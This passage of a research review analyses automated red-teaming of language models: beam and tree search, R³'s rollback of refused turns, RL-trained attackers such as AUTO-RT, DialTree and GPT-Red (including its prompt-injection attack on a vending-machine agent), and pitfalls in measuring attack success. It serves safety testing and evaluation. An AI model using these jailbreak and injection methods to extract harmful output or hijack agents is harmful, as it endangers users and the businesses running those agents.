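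- One version picked them at random.
- Two versions used a value probe, a formula that estimates a conversation's value from the target's activations.
- One version asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to forecast how strongly the target would show the behaviour in the coming turns.

For comparison, Petri ran on the same scenarios until it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. The team repeated each audit ten times. Afterwards, a judge scored every point in each conversation from 0 to 1, and the audit's result was its highest score. The table gives the averages over the 18 behaviours.

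| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, probe trained on average outcomes | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, probe trained on best outcomes | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, forecasts by Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

Beam search with probes raised the peak score by roughly 50% over Petri, with the largest gain on the smallest model. Most of the gain came from beam search, which beat Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the others when choosing at random. Ranking with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10.

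Jao and Lampinen attribute the gain from beam search to its breadth and its repeated scoring of neighbouring branches. The second explanation can't apply to random choice, which uses no scores. Petri's decisions about when to roll back may have been poor, or beam search may have produced more separate chances of a high score from the same number of tokens. The highest of many scores also tends to include the judge's mistakes, so part of the gain may not be real.

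The result is still useful to a tester without a good judge. Trying several messages at each turn and continuing from some of them at random would probably work better than relying on a language model to decide when to go back. But each of these audits used 96 queries, and the experiment doesn't show whether breadth would still help with 20, when every extra branch makes the conversation much shorter.

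### What a tester without activations loses

The probe is a list of weights. The program averages the target's activations at one layer over the latest message and reply, multiplies each average by its weight and adds up the results. To find the weights, Jao and Lampinen judged conversations from earlier audits, used the Bellman backup to give each point in them a value, and fitted the weights to those values. This simple formula can identify a conversation that is heading towards a failure.

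A black-box tester can't read activations, so it has to rank conversations with a judge that reads the text. Comparing that judge with probes that read activations gives a rough estimate of how much restricted access lowers performance. In this experiment, it barely lowered the peak score. The probe trained on best outcomes differed from the judge by at most 0.04 on any model, which could have been due to chance. The probe trained on average outcomes scored 0.05 lower than the judge on the smallest model and 0.05 higher on the largest.

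It did require more computing. Jao and Lampinen took the median of three forecasts for every candidate, which added 288 calls per audit to the judge, Claude Opus 4.8. These calls used none of the queries allowed to the target, so the extra computing is worthwhile for a tester limited mainly by the number of queries.

The comparison may underestimate an outsider's disadvantage. The judge's instructions had a place for the target's actual system prompt, which an outsider would have to leave blank. A simple formula on one layer may also use only a small part of the information in the activations, so a tester with full access might do much better. It is also unclear whether the judge's forecasts helped at all on the largest model, since they beat random choice by only 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.07.

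Access also helps when a target is so well trained that it provides few failures from which to learn a value function. Jao and Lampinen got around this by running conversations from audits of the smallest Gemma 3 model through larger models and recording the larger models' activations. Probes trained on these activations matched those trained on the larger models' own conversations. On the newer Gemma 4 31B, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. All of these models come from one family, so the weights may not carry over as well to another developer's model.

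### Remembering what the target has forgotten

Petri, beam search and tree search all abandon conversations that go badly. A tester with few queries needs to use what those conversations revealed. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tester called R³ that deletes a failed exchange from the target's history but keeps a note of what it tried and why that failed.

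The procedure uses one language model to write messages and another to keep a short summary of the search. After each reply, a judge gives a risk score from 0 to 100, an explanation of the score and a verdict on whether the tester has reached its goal. If the score is higher than any accepted so far, the tester keeps the exchange in the conversation. Otherwise, the tester removes it, records the reason and tries again from the updated summary. Each run uses at most 20 queries, including those in removed exchanges.

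*PLAGUE* (Bhuiya, Aggarwal and Purwar, 2026) had already used this difference between the two memories, which Novikova and colleagues present as new. Its tester, like theirs, deletes a weak exchange from the target's history but keeps it in its own. It also writes a plan at the start and scores each early reply against the current step of the plan, so an opening that does nothing for the final goal can still score high and stay in the conversation.

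R³ has no such lookahead, although its designers describe it as a Markov decision process. If three successive replies would score 20, 10 and 80, it rejects the second because 10 is lower than 20, and may never reach the third. The scores were also poor predictors of later success. Very low scores were associated with failure, but above 20, a higher score was little help in predicting the outcome. Conversations that scored above 80 without reaching the goal went on to succeed 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those that peaked between 40 and 60. Once a conversation has such a high score, almost no new reply can beat it, and the tester wastes its remaining retries.

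On HarmBench, R³ achieved 24.4% of the goals against GPT-4o in a single run and 42.2% within five runs. The best rival achieved 15.6% within five runs, so R³ did better in one run, with a fifth of the query limit. R³ had a similar lead on two of the other five targets. All six targets date from 2024, and a single language model judged every result. The paper's headline improvement of up to 53 percentage points comes from a second list of goals and compares R³ with the weakest rival. Against the strongest rival for the same target, the lead was about 33 points.

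The team also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. The table gives the share of goals reached within five runs, averaged over HarmBench with GPT-4o and the second list with Llama 3 8B.

| Version of R³ | Goals reached | Tokens per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 51.1% | 6,092 |
| Deletes failures and passes on the judge's explanation, but keeps no summary | 48.3% | 6,277 |
| Deletes failures from both memories | 36.1% | 7,570 |
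| Keeps every exchange in the conversation | 35.6% | 6,201 |

Deleting failed attempts barely helped when the tester kept no record of them. Telling the tester why each attempt failed raised the success rate by 12 points. DREAM, which tests AI agents, goes back after a failed step without recording anything, so it may be missing a large gain.

The summary's advantage over the judge's plain explanation is much less certain. The second list counts for half of the average but, judging from its percentages, has only 15 goals. One more success on it would raise the average by 3.3 points, which is more than the 2.8-point gap between the top two versions.

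Novikova and colleagues admit that the summary isn't a Markov state. The full state includes the target's hidden tendency to refuse or comply, and R³ computes no belief about it. The tester acts as if the summary contained everything relevant. They argue that this does little harm because versions that used the raw conversation did no better. But those versions didn't compute a belief either, so the comparison doesn't show how much computing one could help.

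Novikova and colleagues also discuss an objection from Yang and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that multi-turn attacks succeed largely because they give the tester many tries. The ablations suggest that this is not the full explanation, since versions with the same number of retries differed by 15 points. The most direct test would compare R³ with the same number of independent single-turn attempts, which Novikova and colleagues leave for later work.

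### Planning with beliefs about the target

POMCP (Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning) is a tree search designed for hidden states. *Belief Embedding Tree Search* (2026) explains that POMCP represents a belief by a set of particles, each a guess at the complete hidden state. Every simulation starts from a particle drawn from this set. In the earlier example with two types of target, a tester whose probe had just been refused would simulate type B about 89% of the time and type A about 11%. It would try whole plans on these simulated targets and send only the first message of the best plan to the real one.

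Each particle has to describe all the safeguards together. Suppose a product has exactly one of two possible filters, and the tester doesn't know which. If the tester recorded a separate 50% chance for each filter, it would also simulate products with both filters or neither, and plan for targets that can't exist.

This approach would suit a tester with few queries, because its simulations use none of them. But there appears to be no published case of anyone using POMCP or a similar belief-space planner to red-team a language model with hidden safeguards. The nearest examples all differ in some important way:

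- Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to compare their method with POMCP, using 10,000 simulations per decision, but didn't run that comparison. In their red-team task, the hidden state is a simulated computer network.
- *Dynamic Governance of Multi-LLM Agent Systems for Collaborative Conversational Outcomes* (2026) tracks an exact belief about a visitor's intentions in a conversation, with four possible states. It mentions POMCP only as future work.
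- *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) does plan with particles, but the language model helps to build a model of the environment and isn't the system under test.

Belief tracking in conversation is much older than these papers. *Model-based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Management* (2013) describes a dialogue system that kept probabilities for what its user wanted, with separate models of how a user's goals change and how a user with a given goal would respond. A red-teaming version would need similar models of the target's safeguards.

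The main obstacle is probably the simulator, since POMCP needs a program that can produce a plausible reply from each imagined target. A tester could build one by running an open model with different combinations of filters and instructions, and treating each combination as a possible target. Simulating ten thousand conversations per message would take a lot of compute, though a few hundred might be practical. The quality of the plans would depend on how closely these simulated targets behave like the real product.

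### Matching the planner to the target

Rollback takes the fewest queries when the tester sends the whole conversation with each query. With about a hundred queries per goal, beam search with a judge is the best-supported choice, because it works for a black-box tester and clearly beat Petri on all three Gemma models. With about twenty, a single conversation with rollback and a record of failures is better supported, because R³ succeeded with that many queries. Monte Carlo tree search makes more sense when a developer can run thousands of conversations, or when the tester can store and reuse the target's replies.

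Many chat products store the conversation history themselves, so an outside tester can't delete a turn. To try another branch, the tester has to open a new conversation and repeat the earlier messages. The beam search in *Value Probes* would then take at least 360 queries instead of 96. This assumes the target gives the same replies to the repeated messages, which it often won't. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file may be impossible to reset. In these cases, the tester should do most of its searching before it sends anything, by drafting several messages and using a judge or an open model to predict which will work best.

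When replies are noisy, a planner that backs up the best outcome overestimates how well a message would work a second time. Suppose a judge gives the reply to each of two messages a score of 1 with probability 0.3 and a score of 0 otherwise. Each message is worth 0.3 on average, but the better of the two replies averages 0.51. Tree search reduces this overestimate by trying promising messages repeatedly. With few queries and free rollback, however, the tester may not need a reliable message, since it can continue the conversation from a lucky reply. Errors by the judge are more harmful than noise in the replies, because they can lead the tester to continue from a reply that achieved nothing.

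Hidden changes are the hardest case for all of these methods. Deleting a refusal from the conversation doesn't delete it from the provider's records, and Novikova and colleagues suggest that providers could use such records to defend against testers like R³. If each refusal makes a filter stricter, the filter stays stricter even when the tester goes back to an earlier turn.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) lets the tester control a simulator's random-number generator and return the simulator to the same hidden state by repeating the same random seeds. Commercial language models offer no equivalent, because even a provider that accepts a seed may not guarantee the same reply.

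Hidden changes affect beam search somewhat less than tree search, because beam search compares replies from the same turn, while tree search averages old results with new ones. A belief-space planner could in principle predict the changes and avoid messages likely to trigger them. Until someone builds one for language models, a tester that suspects such changes should keep its searches short and send fewer messages it expects the target to refuse.

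## Training the tester before it meets the target

The searches described so far happen mostly during the test and use queries to the target. Reinforcement learning moves much of that search to before the test. A language model practises on targets that its developer can query freely, and training adjusts its weights to make the messages that led to failures more likely. Once the test begins, the model can write each message directly, without trying branches, so it may need only a few queries per goal.

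### Adapting without a belief

A trained policy that takes the whole conversation as input can adapt to a hidden target. It doesn't need a list of possible targets and their reply probabilities, which are required to compute a belief about the target.

In the earlier example, attempt X worked best on type A and attempt Y worked best on type B, which usually refused a harmless probe. Suppose a developer trains a policy on equal numbers of both types, with six queries per search. After a refused probe, trying Y succeeds more often than trying X, so training makes the policy more likely to choose Y. The trained policy does this without calculating the probability of type B, because the mix of targets in training takes the place of the starting probabilities.

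A policy that probes once and then repeats the better attempt succeeds on 77% of type A targets and 56% of type B targets. A policy trained only on type A would instead learn to skip the probe and repeat attempt X, which succeeds on 88% of type A targets but only 11% of type B targets. So a policy learns to adapt only if its training targets differ in which attempt works best.

The tester also has to receive the target's replies. The small network that Mohammedalamen and colleagues trained doesn't receive the latest reply, so it could barely distinguish two targets that answered very differently. A language model that reads the conversation avoids this problem, and so does a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of its earlier inputs.

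### When almost every attempt fails

The tester can learn only when some attempts do better than others. DialTree, introduced in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, compares up to 32 conversations at a time. If one conversation in a thousand succeeds, about 97% of groups of 32 contain no success. Every conversation in those groups earns the same reward, so the tester learns nothing from them.

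Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AUTO-RT*, found that training drifts further from finding failures as targets become safer. With hardly any successes to learn from, it keeps improving secondary aims, such as variety, instead. In their system, one model invents a general strategy and another rewrites a harmful request to follow it. Reinforcement learning trains only the model that invents strategies.

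AUTO-RT stops unpromising attempts early. It checks whether the strategy differs from earlier ones and whether the rewritten request still asks for the same thing. If either check fails, the attempt ends with a penalty. Both checks use only the tester's own text, so an attempt that fails one can end without querying the target.

It also makes rewards more frequent by using a weakened copy of the target. The team fine-tunes the copy on harmful answers until it refuses less often, then tests each attack on both models. The reward is 0 if the copy replies safely, 1 if only the copy fails and 2 if both fail. In the example with groups of 32, a copy that failed 5% of the time would raise the share of groups with at least one success from 3% to 81%.

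Too much fine-tuning would produce a copy whose weaknesses barely resemble the target's. The team therefore makes a series of copies, each less resistant to attack than the last, and looks for attacks that work on one copy but fail on a less resistant one. These reversals suggest that fine-tuning has changed which attacks work, rather than only lowering resistance. The team picks the last copy before reversals become much more common.

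The table gives success rates in percent on the half of HarmBench's goals that the team kept out of training. Each figure is the average for a method's 100 best strategies, except for the plain requests.

| Target | Plain requests | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Imitating successful attacks | AUTO-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 24.8 | 32.0 | 36.9 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.6 | 17.8 | 36.1 | 55.4 |
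| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.7 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.3 | 2.1 | 6.8 | 11.0 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning gained almost nothing on the two Llama models, which refused nearly every plain request. AUTO-RT did much better, though its success rates were still low. The paper's summary gives its overall gain over existing methods as 16.63%. All the success rates for strategies overstate how well they would work on new goals, because the team chose the best 100 by their results on the same goals it used to report success.

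Few outsiders could use this method on a commercial product, because they can't fine-tune the provider's model to refuse less. They would have to fine-tune an open model instead and hope it shares the product's weaknesses.

### Credit for the early turns

Value functions, described in the previous section, let a planner credit an opening message for what follows. Belaire and colleagues train a tester to estimate these values itself. The tester has two levels. At each turn, the upper level reads the conversation and the goal and writes a short guide, such as a persona to adopt. The lower level, which is not given the goal, turns the guide into a message one token at a time.

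The reward for a turn is the harm score of the target's reply minus the harm score of the tester's message. The classifier LlamaGuard gives both scores as probabilities, so a reply that falls just short of harmful gets a higher reward than a flat refusal. The upper level learns to maximise this reward over the whole conversation.

Training the lower level requires knowing which words helped. The program hides single tokens and pairs of tokens from the finished message and measures how much the score changes. It uses pairs because two words may express the same intent, so hiding only one changes little. This takes no extra queries to the target because the classifier rescores the original reply. The result therefore measures the words' effect on the classifier's score, but the target might have answered the shorter message differently.

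Both levels contributed. The table gives the share of HarmBench goals reached within five turns against Llama 3.1 8B.

| Version | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Both levels trained | 75.2% |
| Only the lower level trained, with the upper level frozen | 47.0% |
| Only the upper level trained, with the lower level frozen | 40.7% |
| Lower level alone, with no upper level | 31.2% |
| No training | 2.1% |

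The 75.2% success rate is for a Llama target that saw only the latest message. When Llama saw the whole conversation, the rate was 62.5%. Against GPT-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, the rate rose from 35% with only the latest message to 41% with the whole conversation. The best rival reached 20% when the model saw the whole conversation, and four of the seven rivals never succeeded. Some rivals write single messages, and the team adapted them by pasting earlier turns into the prompt, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

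DialTree branches conversations during training so that early turns get credit for later success. At each turn, it tries four next messages in every active conversation and keeps a random selection of the results. A complete conversation gets a reward of 1 if any reply was harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose six of eight conversations with one opening succeed, and two of eight with another. The average reward is 0.5, so each success counts as +0.5 and each failure as −0.5. The first opening gets a total of +2 and the second −2. Training therefore makes the first opening more likely, even if neither opening drew a harmful reply itself.

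In a smaller version of the experiment, removing the tree lowered the success rate by 9.8 percentage points on average. DialTree also prunes branches that stray from the goal or lack the required format, and without either check the rate fell by 25 points. The success rate rose as the training conversations grew from one turn to five, but fell slightly at seven, probably because a single reward at the end gives too little guidance over a longer conversation.

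Penalising failed conversations also made the tester less likely to produce the required labels that separate its private reasoning from its message, because every failed conversation contains them. Without a fix, nearly all conversations were malformed within 40 training steps, and the reward collapsed. DialTree therefore leaves the labels out of the update when a conversation does worse than average, which kept the malformed share below 50% for most of the training.

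### A controlled comparison of components

Mohammedalamen and colleagues changed one part of a reinforcement-learning tester at a time, whereas the methods above change several at once. Their policy chooses one of five ways to rewrite a prompt template, such as shortening or rephrasing it. A helper model rewrites the template, and the program fills it with several harmful questions and sends them to the target.

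The most informative comparison was between a dense and a sparse reward. The dense reward was each reply's similarity to a reference answer, from 0 to 1. The sparse reward was 1 if that similarity exceeded 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Target | Unmodified questions | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8 | 32.4 | 36.8 |
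| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0 | 31.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3 | 63.1 | 46.4 |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8 | 59.2 | 49.4 |

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and long episodes are the main drivers of success, but these results only partly support that. On the two Llama models, the margins of error for the dense and sparse rewards overlap. On the other two targets, the sparse reward did clearly better. They suggest that dense rewards help against stronger targets, where successes are rare. That fits their tests with filters before and after the target, in which the dense reward did better in every combination. It fits the table less well, because Qwen, where the sparse reward did better, refused more of the unmodified questions than the larger Llama did.

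Longer episodes also had mixed effects. The Llama models failed more often when the tester had up to 50 rewrites per episode, Qwen failed most often with five, and the length made little difference for Tiny-aya. Because the policy doesn't take the target's replies as input, a longer episode gives it more chances to rewrite the template but little more information about the target.

Several other changes did little or made things worse:

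- Adding five more kinds of rewrite lowered success, probably because the tester had more options to learn about in the same amount of training.
- A bonus for reaching a similarity threshold had no measurable benefit.
- Training on 20 questions worked better than training on five or on all 520.
- A different learning algorithm, which estimates the value of each action, performed about as well as the standard one.

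All four targets were small open models, and some reference answers may have been refusals, in which case some failed attacks were counted as successes. The study provides stronger evidence that the best design choices depend on the target than that any particular choice is best overall.

### Repeating the attack that works

A tester that finds one successful pattern early is rewarded for it, and so uses it more and more. Ordinary rewards give it no incentive to look for a second weakness. This is how the question-writing model that Perez and colleagues trained became so repetitive.

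Developers can discourage repetition directly, as AUTO-RT does by penalizing familiar strategies, or they can widen the search. When DialTree tried one message per turn, its training conversations had a Self-BLEU score of 0.55, where lower means more varied. The score fell to 0.16 with four messages but rose to 0.27 with eight, as near-duplicates appeared. Adding Belaire and colleagues' upper level, with its written guides, also made attacks more varied, raising the average distance between them from 0.55 to 0.92.

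These remedies don't change the target, so the old pattern still works. A more thorough remedy is to train the target too, so that it learns to resist whatever the tester keeps repeating.

### GPT-Red

In self-play, the tester and its targets train at the same time. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe how OpenAI used it to train a tester that specialises in prompt injection. One round works as follows:

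1. The program picks an ordinary task, such as finding information in a user's email, and a target to carry it out.
2. It chooses a piece of outside content that the target will read and gives the tester a harmful goal.
3. The tester writes text for that place, tries drafts on the target, reads what happened and revises.
4. The program checks that the final attack changes only what a real outsider could change. An invalid attack earns nothing.
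5. The target continues its task with the attack in place. The tester earns a reward if the target pursues the harmful goal, and the target earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task.

When the team used only one target, the tester often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many targets that resisted different things, it learned to probe for each one's weakness. In one experiment, the team trained a tester against nine fixed models and replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many no longer worked, which suggests that the tester had adapted to each target. The example with types A and B predicts this behaviour for a policy trained on varied targets.

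OpenAI trained GPT-Red starting from GPT-5.5 and used roughly as much compute as it did for the reinforcement learning of its recent commercial models. Wallace and colleagues call this the largest safety training run any developer has published.

For the best-known result, OpenAI ran a copy of a public prompt-injection competition on its own systems, with GPT-5.1 as the target and scenarios that differed from those in GPT-Red's training. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average attack success rate, so it is unclear whether the 13% is the share of scenarios that any human solved or the success rate of a typical human attack. Neither the post nor the paper reports that the humans and GPT-Red had the same number of tries.

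Some of GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and much better when it could query. But GPT-Red also beat GPT-5.5 at the same number of queries, so its training helped too. This advantage may be limited to harder problems. On ten tasks of stealing data from a coding agent, the two models made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. Wallace and colleagues add that humans may still discover kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tries.

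GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending-machine business in OpenAI's office. Given a description of the agent, GPT-Red first practised on a close simulation of it. It then used its attack on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals: cutting an expensive item's price to $0.50, ordering a new item worth over $100 to sell at that same price, and cancelling another customer's order.

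OpenAI trained the tester, built most of the tests, ran the comparison with humans and sells the models it tested. It has an interest in showing both that GPT-Red is strong and that OpenAI's newest model resists it. The company also keeps GPT-Red private for safety reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the experiments. An independent group could still check how strong GPT-Red is without its weights if OpenAI ran it on scenarios and targets that the group had chosen and kept secret.

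### Three separate query counts

A trained tester can seem to use very few queries because most reports count only those in the final test. A fair count also includes the queries it used in training and any it sent to a stand-in, such as a simulation, just before the test.

| Tester | Practice | Practice target | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belaire and colleagues | About 10,000 turns for each trained tester | An open model with 8 billion parameters | Up to 5 or 30 turns per goal |
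| DialTree | Up to 32 conversations per goal in each update, with 500 goals | An open model with 1 billion parameters | Up to 5 turns per goal |
| AUTO-RT | Up to 9,000 samples | The target itself and its weakened copy | No separate target, so practice uses up the real budget |
| GPT-Red | Computing on the scale of a commercial training run, with no query count | OpenAI's own models up to GPT-5.5 | A limited number of drafts per attack, or a simulation followed by the live system |

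GPT-Red probably made millions of queries during training, although OpenAI describes the scale only in terms of computing. Each query could start a long run by an agent with tools. During training, GPT-Red often had access to the target's full record of actions and its output probabilities, so one query provided far more information than an outsider gets from a short reply.

Training a tester reduces total queries only if it is used on enough goals. As a rough example, suppose a trained tester needs 10,000 practice queries and then five queries per goal, while an untrained search needs 40 per goal, which is about what DialTree reports for PAIR. The trained tester uses fewer queries in total only if there are at least 286 goals. For a list of 200 goals, it would use 11,000 queries and the untrained search 8,000.

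The number of training queries matters less than which model receives them. Ten thousand queries to a small open model cost little and can't get an account suspended, but the same number sent to a commercial product would exceed any small query budget. A tester with 20 queries can therefore benefit from reinforcement learning only if someone has already trained a suitable policy on other targets and what it learned still works on the new one.

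### Whether practice carries over

DialTree is the most striking case of transfer. After practising against one very small model, it achieved an average of 81.5% of HarmBench goals on 12 other models, while the next-best method averaged about 37%. DialTree used a single conversation of up to five turns per goal, with no tree search. Its success rate was 90% on GPT-4.1-mini, 71% on Claude 4 Sonnet and a low of 53.5% on GPT-oss-20B. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier.

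DialTree trained against only one target, so its reinforcement learning could not teach it to tell models apart. In 26.1% of conversations, the target's first reply was harmful, and DialTree had written the message that prompted it without seeing any of the target's output. DialTree may adjust to replies in later turns, but much of its transfer to other models probably comes from weaknesses that many language models share.

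Shared weaknesses become less common as developers fix them. Belaire and colleagues trained their tester against a Llama model, and it reached about a third fewer goals on GPT-5.4-mini than on Llama 3.1 8B when both targets saw the whole conversation. Wallace and colleagues found that a tester trained against one fixed target got better at attacking that target but did worse on others.

Transfer is therefore most likely when the practice targets are varied and the real target resembles at least some of them. The resemblance has to include the safeguards around the model, because a tester trained on an open model without filters can't learn how a product's filters respond. The vending-machine test worked with a close simulation of the whole agent, which outsiders rarely have.

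A target can also change after the tester's training ends. Liu and colleagues defended Vicuna 7B against the strategies from a first round of attacks and then attacked it again. AUTO-RT's success rate fell from 56.4% to 46.8%, while that of the method that imitated successful attacks fell from 36.9% to 5.2%. AUTO-RT's attacks were varied, so it still had others to use.

GPT-5.6 was a harder target because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-Red's attacks. In the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts against it succeeded. This isn't comparable with the 84% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of scenarios rather than attempts. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 56% of the time. On attacks and types of task that OpenAI had held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks.

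OpenAI responds to such changes by training a stronger tester for each generation of models. A tester with few queries can't retrain, but it can detect when its practice no longer applies. Suppose a policy succeeded on 60% of goals against its practice targets, then fails on the first ten goals in the real test. If its success rate were still 60%, this would happen only about once in 10,000 tests. The tester should stop relying on the policy and spend its remaining queries on a search that learns from each reply.

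Targets that change during a conversation are harder to handle. None of these testers practised against a target whose safeguards became stricter after each refusal, so their training gave them no incentive to avoid early refusals. A developer could add such targets to the practice set, and a policy that reads the conversation might then learn to respond to them, as it can to a refused probe.

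## Measuring how well a search did

Red-teaming studies often report results in different units. GPT-Red, for example, reports success rates per scenario and per attempt. The choice of unit can change which method looks best for a small query budget.

### Four measures of one search

Researchers mostly report one of these four figures. In the examples below, each attempt is a single query.

- Success per attempt is the share of all attempts that the judge counts as successful.
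- Success@K is the share of goals that the tester achieves within K attempts.
- Mean queries among successes is the average length of the searches that succeeded. It ignores the failed ones.
- Mean attempts with failures charged the full budget is an average over all goals. A failed search counts as if it had used every query allowed.

If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. A researcher could truthfully describe the same search as 5% or 64% successful. The 64% figure holds only if all goals are equally hard. If attempts succeed 10% of the time on half the goals and never on the other half, the average is still 5%, but Success@20 is 44%.

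The choice of measure can also change which of two methods scores better. Suppose each method may use up to ten queries per goal. Method A achieves 20% of the goals, each in two queries. Method B achieves the same 20% in two queries each and another 60% in ten each.

| Measure | Method A | Method B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean queries among successes | 2 | 8 | A |
| Mean attempts, with failures charged 10 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Neither |
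| Success@10 | 20% | 80% | B |

Method B succeeds on every goal that A does, just as fast, and on many more. Yet the mean among successes makes B look four times slower, because its successes include the harder goals on which A failed. The second measure produces a tie because it counts a success on the tenth query the same as a failure. Counting each failure as 20 queries would break the tie in B's favour (10.4 against 16.4), but that number is arbitrary.

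Researchers should therefore plot Success@K for every K up to the full budget. Here the two curves are identical up to nine queries, and B's rises to 80% at the tenth. A tester with ten queries should choose B, but either method would do for a tester with five. Plotting the curve only requires recording which query first achieved each goal.

One long run doesn't always give the right curve for shorter budgets. In the earlier example with two types of target, the best plan for six queries started with a harmless probe, but the best plan for two queries didn't. Stopping the six-query plan after two queries would therefore underestimate how well the planner does with a budget of two. A planner that takes its budget into account needs a separate run for each budget.

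### When two success rates can be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates survival for future patients. They argue that success rates can be compared only if the underlying probabilities are of the same kind, unlike three-year survival on one drug and two-year survival on another. Each rate must also be a valid measurement, which depends on the test goals and the judge.

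They found a published comparison that breaks the first condition. On Llama 2 13B, a method called Generation Exploitation had a reported success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for GCG, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request. But GCG got only one reply per request, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its words. A classifier then chose the most promising of the 392 for the judge. With that many replies, even a 1% chance of success per reply gives a 98% chance of at least one success. They suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 tries, using the strings it produces during its search.

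Chouldechova and colleagues collected 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting. The success rate per reply stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 replies rose with temperature. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but raised others from almost no chance of success to a small one. A request with a 3% chance of success per reply has a 78% chance of at least one success in 49 replies.

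A new method should therefore have to beat plain repetition, which means sending the unaltered request as many times as the method sends its attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues tested repetition on Llama 2 7B, sampling 50 replies to each of 160 requests at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study that allowed each method about 50 tries, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% on the same model, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough. Scoring 50 replies per request also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

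Many of the 160 requests were poor tests in any case. Their creators intended each one to violate a provider's usage policy, but the earlier study counted 31% as successes on Llama 2 7B at the first try, without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several merely asked whether the model could do something. A high success rate on such requests doesn't show that a target is unsafe.

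The instructions given to the tester can also affect the result. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) changed only the instructions and kept the attack method (PAIR), tester model and judge the same. They tried 45 versions against five open models, in 22,500 attacks. Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both produced more successes than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples of harm did better, and those with an explicit definition of harm did worse. The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker, because all 45 versions came from five original texts that differed in many other ways. Feffer and colleagues conclude that researchers should publish their instructions along with their results.

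A fair comparison of two methods, A and B, therefore uses the same goals, number of target replies, limit on reply length and judge for both. It should also compare their results goal by goal. Suppose they get different results on only ten of 100 goals, and B succeeds on eight of those. B's success rate is then six points higher, but two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven 11% of the time.

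### How a judge's errors change the result

A judge makes a false positive when it counts a harmless reply as a success, and a false negative when it misses a real one. If FPR and FNR are the rates of these errors and α is the true success rate, the expected observed rate is

observed rate = (1 − FNR) × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The first term counts the real successes the judge catches, and the second counts the harmless replies it wrongly flags. The formula applies to one judged reply per goal.

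Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that are equally easy to attack. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet one looks much safer than the other. The error rates in the table are the only ones that fit their numbers.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| False-negative rate | 24% | 10% |
| False-positive rate | 16% | 30% |
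| Expected observed success rate | 46% | 60% |

Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the calculation:

α = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (1 − FNR − FPR)

For system A, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50, and for system B (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ 0.60 = 0.50. But the rates have to come from the same target and the same attack method. For example, an attack that makes a model produce confused text may cause false positives that ordinary replies don't.

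Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the same attack, the rates were 64% and 36%.

False positives distort the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time, and the judge has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%, the observed success rate is 6.7%, and almost three-quarters of the reported successes are false.

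### How searching multiplies false positives

A search can make a judge's errors worse if the judge's score guides the tester, because the tester learns to get high scores from that judge. Suppose a judge gives high scores to any reply that begins with enthusiastic agreement. The tester may then find messages that make the target agree warmly but say nothing harmful. The search treats these replies as real failures and looks for more of them.

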